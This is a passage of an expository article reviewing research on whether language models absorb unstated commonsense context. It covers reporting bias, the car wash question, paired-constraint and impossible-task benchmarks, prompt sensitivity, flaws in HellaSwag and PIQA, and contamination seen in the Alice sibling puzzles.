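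Gordon and Van Durme partly explain the bias with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People also prefer to talk about interesting things. Everyone learns some facts before they can speak, such as that nobody can grab an object that is out of reach, so these facts hardly appear in text and a sergeant leaves them out of an order.

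The training objective strengthens the objection because it pushes a model to match frequencies in text rather than in the world. If "melted" comes next in a fraction q of all sentences like the one about the ice cream, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "melted" a probability of q.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, put this question to the test on three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They asked the models to complete phrases such as "The person is ..." and compared the scores for twenty actions and events with estimates of how often each happens in a lifetime. A person breathes about 660 million times, and about one death in 229 is a murder. Yet in the web text, being murdered scored 8.5 times as high as breathing. The ratio was 9.7 for RoBERTa, 4.6 for GPT-2 and 2.5 for BERT, so GPT-2 and BERT distorted this pair less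 than the text did. Over the whole list, however, all three models were further from reality than the raw word counts, mainly because they overestimated rare events such as dying.

"The person is breathing" is an odd thing to write, so a model that gives it a low score has predicted text correctly. The same model might still answer correctly if asked which event is more common. A newspaper editor could likewise complete "Police said the man was ..." with "murdered" while knowing that most men are not murdered. Shwartz and Choi warn that a model's scores are not probabilities of events, although researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility. The harder question is whether models learn how common an event is separately from how often people mention it.

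### Indirect mention

Gordon and Van Durme offer one reply to their own objection. People rarely state the obvious, but they presuppose it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person normally has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" would be strange to say if dropped glasses did not usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. An attentive reader can recover a good deal of common sense from such sentences. This does not always work, since "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests only that pencils are not always blue.

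Shwartz and Choi tried to use this in a test where a model has to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They added statements to the prompts saying that an expected outcome did not happen, following the pattern "yet somehow she did not lose her appetite". This usually made the results slightly worse. GPT-2 XL, for example, fell from 61 to 60 per cent. The models handled negation badly, and rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. These models were tiny by present standards, and they failed to use such sentences at test time. The result does not rule out that a larger model could learn from the millions of similar sentences in its training data.

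### Scale

Colour gives a cleaner test because it is easy to find out what colour things are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (*The World of an Octopus*, 2021) collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects and found that language models' answers followed the distorted frequencies in text more closely than they followed the judgements. For instance, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books, and RoBERTa likewise gives green as the colour of most bananas.

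A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the test on much larger models. The 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, are the most informative because people have least reason to mention that colour. Choosing the colour that occurs most often next to the object's name in books was right for 43.9 per cent of them. The small models from the earlier study got between 34 and 43 per cent. After five example questions, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM got 82.3 and 80.8 per cent respectively. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and judged only one, a red picnic basket, to be a clear mistake.

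Unlike the smaller models, the largest ones were also closer to people's judgements than to the word counts. This is good evidence that a model can learn a fact that its training text understates, but Liu and colleagues point out that it does not show how. They counted only colours right next to the object's name, so a large model may have learned from longer passages that state the colour outright. They also do not claim that success with colours extends to visual reasoning in general. The example questions also mattered a lot, since the same PaLM model got only 53 per cent without them.

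### Images

A photograph of a banana shows its colour even if nobody mentions it, so images seem an obvious way to avoid reporting bias. Paik and colleagues found that models trained on both images and text were less affected by this bias.

But most models that learn from pictures learn from captioned pictures, and people leave things out of captions too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied these omissions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looking at spatial relations, counting, negation and temporal order. Someone posting a photograph writes "at the game today!" and not how many people are standing behind the field. They estimate that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, really describe a spatial relation.

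They then tested OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION to score how well a caption fits an image. The models had to choose the right caption for a picture or, in the counting task, the right number. The table compares a small and a large OpenCLIP model with OpenAI's o1, whose training data is not public. All figures are percentages, and human annotators scored 100 on every task.

| Skill | LAION captions that use it | Small OpenCLIP | Large OpenCLIP | o1 | Chance |
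|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1 | 30.6 | 26.0 | 97.6 | 25.0 |
| Counting | 1.7 | 43.4 | 60.0 | 88.2 | 11.1 |
| Negation | 0.1 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 64.7 | 25.0 |
| Temporal order | 0.2 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 97.0 | 50.0 |

Only counting, the skill that captions mention most, improved much with size. On negation, both OpenCLIP models did worse than chance because they tended to ignore the word "not" and chose captions that denied something visible in the picture. Kamath and colleagues also fitted trends to 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion images. More computing power did not improve performance on spatial relations or temporal order, and improved it very little on negation. Reaching human level at counting would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help, which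 suggests that people leave out much the same things whatever language they write in.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot fix reporting bias. They make a strong case for this type of model and data, though they acknowledge that the trends could fail at much larger scales. The conclusion does not carry over easily to all models, because OpenCLIP only has to match captions to pictures, an objective that some researchers blame for being too easy. The commercial models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, did far better on spatial relations but remained weak on negation, scoring between 22 and 65 per cent. Size may not explain the improvement, since Qwen2-VL, with only seven billion parameters, scored 98.3 per cent on spatial relations, while the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7. This suggests that the choice of training data matters more than the amount.

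Models that predict the next frame of raw video do not depend on captions to describe what it shows. How much physics they learn this way is a separate empirical question. Video can teach them little about purposes, which a camera does not record.

As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues propose asking people for what they normally omit. When they gave annotators the instructions from a standard captioning project, 2 captions in 100 used negation and 2 described temporal order. When they asked for each explicitly, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. They lacked the resources to train a large model on such captions, so they further trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, of which 39 per cent involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

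Having people write down some of the background knowledge these models lacked produced only a small gain, but that gain weakens the claim that models absorb such knowledge without anyone writing it down. A model trained on an army's own orders and reports would probably lack background knowledge too, because those documents leave out what every soldier already knows. The army could ask experienced drivers to annotate old orders with the limits they would have respected without being told, such as when to turn back and whom to let past.

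## The case that models hold the knowledge but apply it unreliably

The intermediate view is that a model can hold the knowledge that a loaded vehicle should keep off a weak bridge and still recommend driving one across, because that knowledge does not reliably determine its recommendations. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) summarizes this view in its title.

Showing that a model holds a fact but applies it unreliably requires evidence both that the model can produce the fact and that it gives advice that ignores it. If a model recommends a route over a weak bridge, it may never have learned about weak bridges. A correct answer to a direct question about weak bridges does not show that the model would use that knowledge when planning a route.

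### The car wash question

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the standard example to a Mastodon post. In February 2026 a user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four said he should walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that decides which action can work.

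Within days, Wunderlich had put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asking each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose "drive". Over ten tries each, five chose it every time and 33 never did. The models that wrongly chose "walk" gave much the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

When the company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two choices, only 71.5 per cent said "drive". People who discuss the question often assume that everyone gets it right, and Wunderlich's article opens by claiming that any human "instinctively knows" the answer. Nobody knows how many of the others misunderstood the question and how many tapped a button without reading it. Wunderlich remarks that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, did about as well as the average person. But the 71.5 per cent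 is a share of people, most of whom would presumably give the same answer if asked again, while GPT-5 gave both answers to an identical prompt.

The evidence suggests that the correct answer was accessible to at least one of the 33 models that never gave it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Wunderlich concludes that it "isn't accessible" to any of them. In one run the model wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then recommended walking. Jo asked the same model the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of the trials. Jo concedes that this follow-up is leading, but it doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, so the model must have had that fact already.

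Correct answers can also mislead. Perplexity's Sonar chose the correct answer, "drive", on the single try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It made the same argument in all ten repeats but chose "walk" each time.

### How the constraint enters the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how much the hidden constraint affects a model's choice. They used seven models with publicly available parameters, so that they could read off the exact probability of each answer. For each question they calculated a score:

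s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At a score of 4.9, for example, "walk" is about 134 times as probable, since e^4.9 ≈ 134.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a question about going out for coffee, where distance should matter because the car is not needed. If the constraint determined the answer, the car wash score would be below zero and about the same at every distance.

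No model's score stayed level as the distance changed. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop (the correlations ran from 0.80 to 0.97). The car wash scores were 2.0 to 10.1 lower on average. In Qwen3-32B, for instance, the score at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. This model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. At 1 kilometre it still favoured walking to the car wash, which would leave the car behind. The need to bring the car counted as one reason to drive, but a short distance could outweigh it.

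Six of the seven models preferred walking on all six wordings of the original question. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six, but its score also fell with distance. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it had only a weak preference for walking, with a score of 0.9, so a small shift was enough to make it choose driving. Other results support Li and colleagues' doubts about its correct answers. It said "drive" once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test, and it came last of 14 models in a broader test by Li and colleagues.

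A high correlation in the sweeps doesn't show that the constraint lowers the score equally at every distance, because correlation compares the shapes of two curves and ignores how steep they are. In Qwen3-4B the gap was 13.9 at 10 metres and 10.1 on average. More importantly, Li and colleagues measured the probabilities before the model had written any reasoning, so the scores describe its immediate answers. A constraint that only shifts the score can also be enough in practice. When they varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job, five of six models rejected that shop at every price.

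### Scoring questions in pairs

The broader test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts about everyday decisions. In some, the method can't work, such as carrying a sofa on foot, and in others the shop is closed or doesn't offer the service. Where a hidden constraint applied, the 14 models were right 84.2 per cent of the time on average. They scored lowest, at 61.5 per cent, on presence constraints, where an object has to be at the destination. In 19 scenarios that varied the strength of the misleading detail across three levels, accuracy fell from 84.3 per cent when it was weak to 70.0 per cent when it was strong.

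A model could score well on such questions by always choosing the cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each in two nearly identical versions. The constraint applies in the "Active" version, and a small edit removes it in the "Removed" version. In one pair, the only change is from a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four agreed on the best action and the edit reversed that choice.

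Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint is gone. Selectivity is how far the choice changes between the two versions:

S = p_A − p_R

Selective balanced accuracy (SBA) averages the model's accuracy on the two versions:

SBA = ½(p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S)/2

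A model that always answers "drive" gets every Active question right, but its p_A and p_R are both 1, so its selectivity (S) is 0 and its SBA is 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, so S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and SBA = (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. All of its errors came from applying an absent constraint, which it did in 18 per cent of trials, so scoring only the Active versions would have missed them.

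Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026, asking each question seven times. The table shows the results for five of the models and, for comparison, for the people who validated the questions.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
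| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, and nine of the ten were less selective than the human raters. The raters' score of 0.867 is optimistic, because their agreement decided which scenarios went into the test. The 95 per cent intervals for three of the nine lower-scoring models also include that score, so the best models may be about as selective as the raters, though GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout clearly are not.

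Models again most often missed presence constraints, which require an object to be at the destination. Across all ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these constraints and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47 per cent of presence trials, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on them. Only 16 of the 100 scenarios involve presence, and Li and colleagues label the breakdown by constraint type exploratory.

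Both kinds of error would matter on the water run. The vehicle could miss the constraint and drive onto the weak bridge, or it could treat every bridge as weak and take a needless detour while the platoon goes thirsty. A vehicle that made the second error would still get a perfect score on a test that included only weak bridges.

The same error can occur in grading. Many researchers use a language model to grade answers, and Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a grader. When they gave it notes describing the constraint from the Active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. Without those notes, it graded every answer correctly.

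### Missing or unused

CORE-100 measures whether a model's choice follows the constraint, but it can't show why a model fails. When Li and colleagues added a clause to each scenario stating the relevant fact, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on Active questions rose from 80 to 97 per cent. An irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the couch's grey cover, made almost no difference. But stating the fact would help a model that lacked it as well as one that had it and failed to use it.

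*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, was released in July 2026 and has 1,145 requests for a plan or calculation that cannot work. In one, the model is asked how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of fine sand in an open funnel, given the worker's walking pace, the load limit and the cost per trip. In another, someone plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise an exam mark released the day before yesterday. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and declines to produce the plan.

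Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8 per cent of items. Eight models avoided it in less than 30 per cent. The models avoided it less often when the question contained more irrelevant figures.

These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected items that models had failed. They tested each candidate item on one of four strong models, kept it if the model failed and the wording was natural enough, and rewrote it to hide the trap better if the model passed. All four were also among the 12 models in the final test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses. They report no human scores, so it is unknown how many people would also start counting trips with the funnel.

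To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to answers that had pointed out the problem early but supplied the plan anyway. They questioned four models again about these items in three ways:

- They repeated the item with a hint that its premise might be impossible.
- They repeated it with a statement that it was a trap, and asked the model to explain why.
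- They dropped the story and asked only whether the underlying claim was physically realistic.

The third version is the most informative because it removes the figures and the request for a plan. The models then answered correctly in 90.1 to 96.5 per cent of cases. The hint alone worked about as well for three of the models, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it worked in only 60.1 per cent of cases.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is suppressed rather than absent. Their experiment supports this only for answers that had already named the problem, which left little doubt that the model had the knowledge. They didn't repeat the questions for answers that raised no objection, where the model might really lack the knowledge. By their count, such answers made up 59.7 per cent of all items for DeepSeek R1, and answers that named the problem and then complied made up 16.1 per cent.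 They also didn't ask matching questions about possible tasks, so a model that called everything impossible would have scored perfectly.

The experiment is still good evidence that a model can state an objection and then act against it. Jo's follow-up question is better evidence that a model may have the knowledge even when its answer doesn't mention it, though it covers one model and one question.

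A model's performance can depend heavily on the form of the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but came tenth of 12 on SaliTrap, where it avoided the trap in only 14.4 per cent of items. Neither paper explains the difference, but the tests' designs may explain it. CORE-100 offers two actions, one of which works, so a model that has noticed the constraint only has to pick the right one. In SaliTrap no action works, and the model has to turn down the user's request in its own words. V4 Pro pointed out the problem early in about 48 per cent of items, but in more than two thirds of those it went on to produce the plan.

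Only four models have scores on both tests, and their order nearly reversed. From best to worst, the order on CORE-100 was DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On SaliTrap it was Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that tends to infer constraints everywhere loses points on CORE-100 but can only gain them on SaliTrap, where every request is impossible. This may be part of why GPT-5.4 did relatively well on SaliTrap, though four models are too few to be sure. The uncrewed vehicle would need both abilities, since it has to choose the right track when there is one and tell the sergeant when there isn't.

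### Whether better prompts fix it

If a model has a fact but doesn't use it, a better prompt might be enough, which would be much easier than supplying missing facts. Early results looked promising. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work through four headings (situation, task, action and result) before answering the car wash question, its accuracy rose from 0 to 85 per cent over 20 trials. Giving it facts about the user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised accuracy to only 30 per cent.

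According to Jo, the "task" heading makes the model write down the goal before it chooses, and what it has written then influences the choice. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and as getting the person there in the three failures. This fits the intermediate view well, because the template contains no facts about cars.

The improvement did not carry over to a real product. A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), put the same template into an interview-coaching program's instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines. With the short prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials and in all 100 additional trials. With the long prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

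Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, found that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. The 20 trials that scored zero were different, because Jo's scoring program found no mention of the constraint in any of them. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which may have left too little room for the reasoning.

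Both of Jo's studies use one question and one family of models. Jo didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the perfect score may be partly due to the newer model. Neither study includes a version of the question in which walking is the right answer, so a template that made the model always answer "drive" would have scored just as well.

Li and colleagues tested for this by trying three prompts on four models: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a gain in selectivity that was still significant after statistical correction, an increase of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions had raised its score on HOB from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent, counting a question as right only if all ten answers were right. On CORE-100 the same prompt lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because the model applied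 absent constraints more often. HOB and CORE-100 differ in several ways, so the paired scoring may not explain the whole discrepancy.

A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints about 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on Active questions hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have shown no harm.

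Wu and colleagues report larger gains. A short instruction to check first whether the tools and materials could do the job raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's avoidance rate on SaliTrap from 13.4 to 42.5 per cent. But every item on SaliTrap is impossible, so this could reflect better judgement or just more suspicion. To tell which, someone would have to give the model the same instruction but replace the funnel with a bucket, which makes the task possible, and see whether it still calculated the number of trips.

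Anyone planning to put a model in a vehicle should test it with the full set of instructions it will have in use. A military system's prompt would probably be long, with rules on message formats, reporting and safety, and it might well require the model to give its answer first, as the coaching program did.

### How much the failures matter

According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the car wash answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent. One reply is that trick questions are unrepresentative. SaliTrap's questions clearly are, and CORE-100's are a little artificial too. CORE-100's raters gave the Active versions about 4 out of 5 for naturalness, and Li and colleagues lowered their minimum from 4 to 3 because the original threshold would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. None of these tests samples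 requests that people actually make, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model would give bad advice in a normal week.

The reply is less convincing for military use than for office use. The failures occur mostly when a rule that usually works, such as walking short distances, conflicts with an unstated fact. An enemy has good reason to create such conflicts, for example by leaving a short road open as a trap for a vehicle that always prefers the shortest open road. Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap in a similar way, by repeatedly changing a scenario until a model failed.

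Another reply is that people fail too, which the 71.5 per cent figure supports. That figure also shows that a benchmark needs a human baseline before anyone calls its questions easy. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) describes its 100 questions in 20 categories as trivially easy for humans, but has no formal human baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best of the eight models, with 80.3 per cent, and average accuracy on questions with implicit physical constraints was 40 per cent. Every model failed three of the questions on every run. Without human scores, those failures could reflect real blind spots in the models or flaws in the questions. Each category has only five questions, and the paper reports ten runs per question in one place but gives totals that imply three.

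An error rate that an army tolerates in individual drivers may still be too high for a fleet that runs on a single model. Different drivers make different mistakes, and one of them may question a bad plan, but twenty vehicles with the same model could all take the same wrong turning.

Good evidence supports the third reply, that newer models are improving. On Tang's questions, accuracy rose from 39.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 70.7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly every time in Wunderlich's test, while every earlier Claude model failed it every time. But progress has not been steady. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. On SaliTrap, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the older R1.

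The car wash question is no longer much use for measuring progress, because so many people have published the answer. A model could answer correctly without working anything out if its training data contained the question or a near copy, a problem called contamination. Models that search the web can also find the answer. Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, later posted a model's response to the question that cited "top models like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 that pass the test". Paired questions reduce the problem, since a model that has memorized "drive" will fail the version about buying a gift card. But the paired scores cover only models available in July 2026, so they don't show whether later ones are more selective.

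## What commonsense benchmark scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Leading models now score high on most well-known commonsense benchmarks, and people who think models absorb commonsense context cite these scores as evidence. Sceptics reply that a model can score well without common sense, for example by picking up clues in the wording of the answers or by having seen the questions in training.

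### How the tests work

In a Winograd schema, the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. One of them, which *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) uses as its example, is about a delivery truck that zooms past a school bus "because it was going so fast". "It" is the truck. If "slow" replaces "fast", "it" becomes the bus. A program that only knows which words tend to occur together gets little help, because the two versions share almost all their words. (The paired questions in CORE-100 use the same idea.)

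The four other tests that researchers cite most often are much larger:

- **WinoGrande** extends the Winograd format to tens of thousands of sentences written by online workers. The model fills a blank with one of two words. An item in this style might be "The trailer would not fit in the shed because the _ was too small."
- **HellaSwag** gives the start of a passage and four endings. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In a wrong one, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head.
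- **PIQA** has about 21,000 questions on everyday physical tasks, with two options each. To separate a yolk from the white with a plastic bottle, for instance, should you squeeze the bottle, hold it against the yolk and let go, or hold it against the yolk and keep pushing?
- **CommonsenseQA** has about 12,000 questions with five options. One asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain.

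*Watson & Holmes* (2026) gives the sizes of the last two tests and describes CommonsenseQA's questions as obvious to humans but challenging for AI models. That was true when the tests came out, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers at that time.

| Test | Guessing | People | Best model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (2018) | 20 | 89 | 56 |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 25 | 95 | under 50 |
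| WinoGrande (2019) | 50 | 94 | 79 |
| PIQA (2019) | 50 | 95 | 77 |

Programs also did poorly on the Winograd format. In a 2016 competition, the best entry scored 58 per cent on a first round of similar pronoun questions.

The gap between models and people closed quickly. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, level with people, and 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande. These tests can no longer separate the strongest models. But Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues point out in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) that developers of smaller open models, such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, still report HellaSwag scores.

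### Answering without the question

In 2023 the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a survey of 139 commonsense benchmarks, 102 of them text-based, and found that poor questions were a common problem. HellaSwag is a good example because most of its defects come from how its developers built it.

*HellaSwag* (2019) took passages from WikiHow and from descriptions of videos, kept the real next sentence as the right answer, and used the first GPT model to write the wrong ones. In a process called adversarial filtering, a second model tried to tell the real endings from the fakes, and the developers repeatedly replaced the fakes it spotted easily until it did badly. The paper describes the result as "adversarial to the most robust models available". But a current model may easily reject a fake that fooled a model in 2019. For example, one wrong ending about car seats recommends "vinyl,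 vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the public test set. The model flagged absurd wrong answers in 85.1 per cent of them, spelling or grammar errors in the wrong answers in 68.6 per cent, and more than one acceptable answer in 8 per cent. On a sample that people also checked, its labels matched the human labels about as often as those matched one another.

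When ten models were given only the four endings, without the questions, 68 per cent of their answers stayed the same on average. Nearly as many stayed the same when the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" replaced the question. All ten models answered the same 18 per cent of the questions correctly without seeing them.

The 68 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that reads the question properly will also keep its answer without the question whenever the ending that is most plausible on its own is the right one. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with the question and 70 per cent without it, so it did use the question. The 70 per cent is more damaging, because guessing would give 25 per cent. A HellaSwag score of 70 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the model needed to read the question.

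Chizhov and colleagues ran the same check on other tests with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model. A simple way to compare the results is to ask how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives without the question. If a is its accuracy with the question, a₀ its accuracy without it and g the accuracy of guessing, the surviving share is:

(a₀ − g) / (a − g)

| Test | With question (%) | Without question (%) | Guessing (%) | Surviving share |
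|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 64.6 | 25 | 0.73 |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 77.1 | 50 | 0.74 |
| WinoGrande | 58.9 | 49.8 | 50 | 0 |

About three quarters of the advantage remains on both HellaSwag and PIQA, but it probably reflects different abilities on each. On HellaSwag, a model that rejects the option about vinyl seats has shown that it can recognize bad prose. In the PIQA item about the egg, a person could see without reading the question that pushing a bottle harder against a yolk won't suck it up. Some of the remaining advantage on PIQA may therefore reflect physical knowledge, although Chizhov and colleagues treat it as a defect.

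WinoGrande passes the check for whether answers can be guessed from the options alone, but only because its options are single words, such as "trailer" and "shed", that give no basis for choosing without the sentence. Gemma 3 12B scored only nine points above chance even when it was given the sentence.

The length of an ending also helps models pick the right one. HellaSwag's right endings are often longer than the wrong ones, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 72 per cent when the right ending was the longest and 59 per cent when it wasn't.

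A multiple-choice test also guarantees that one of the options is right. When Chizhov and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above", Gemma 3 12B switched to it on only 5 to 8 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. *Does AI understand common sense?* (Lee, 2024) describes a similar result from earlier models, which still clearly preferred one of the options after Ke Shen of the University of Southern California replaced each right answer with another wrong one. A vehicle that has only ever had to pick the best of three tracks will pick one even if all three tracks to Second Platoon on the north road are impassable.

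Lee also reports that RoBERTa's scores fell significantly when Shen trained it on one commonsense benchmark and tested it on others. The result is mainly of historical interest, because RoBERTa dates from 2019 and developers no longer train models separately for each benchmark. It still shows why a high score on one benchmark was never good evidence of general common sense.

### Checking for contamination

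Contamination can raise a score even on a perfectly written test. The most direct check is to search the training data for copies of the test questions. Few developers of leading models publish their data, so outsiders mostly have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour.

One way to check whether a model has memorized a benchmark's answers is to look at its errors. Models that answered HellaSwag without the question often gave the same wrong answer as they had with it, whereas a model that had memorized the answer key would have been right. Chizhov and colleagues also measured how closely each test question resembled its nearest neighbour among HellaSwag's published training questions. This resemblance did not significantly affect whether a model kept its answer when the question was removed. They conclude that contamination is not the main explanation for their results, though they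 can't exclude it for models whose training data is secret.

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its release. If the model scores much higher on the old questions, and the new ones are no harder, the old ones were probably in its training data. A study of a simple family puzzle used this method.

### The Alice in Wonderland problems

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem they named after *Alice in Wonderland*. A girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is a sister too. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters. The problem relies on a small piece of commonsense context because it doesn't state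 that Alice is her brothers' sister.

The researchers wrote four versions of the problem that differed only in their numbers, none larger than seven, and gave each version to the models at least 30 times. A model that understood the problem should do about equally well on all four. GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time but almost never solved another. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o was right 59 per cent of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent and GPT-4 48 per cent. Most of the other models scored well below 40 per cent, and some never gave a correct answer.

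Three control questions about the same family helped to narrow down the cause:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

The models did well on all three, and most of the swings disappeared. The third control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original problem and also requires the model to count Alice as a girl. So the models could read the numbers, add them and keep track of Alice's sex, but they did not reliably count her among her brother's sisters. This fits the intermediate view. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, treat this as a separate kind of failure, in which performance looks adequate but is unstable. An average score conceals the instability, because a model that is right half the time on each of the four versions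 gets the same 50 per cent as one that is always right on two and always wrong on the other two.

The evidence for contamination comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nezhurina and colleagues published the original problem in May 2024, and Anthropic released the model in June. The model solved all four versions almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related problem that included both Alice and Bob and that nobody outside the team had seen before the model's release.

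To test whether contamination could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent on most versions of that problem. It also did well on the Bob version but still failed the problem with both names. Contamination is therefore a plausible explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, but it isn't proven, because a model could also have learned this narrow skill from similar puzzles.

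Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, did better. To reduce the risk of contamination, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on newer problems, including one that replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. Scores still varied widely between versions of the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97 per cent on MATH-500, a set of advanced school mathematics problems, and 59 per cent on the friends problem. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output scored 94 per cent on MATH-500 and 0.3 per cent on the friends problem.

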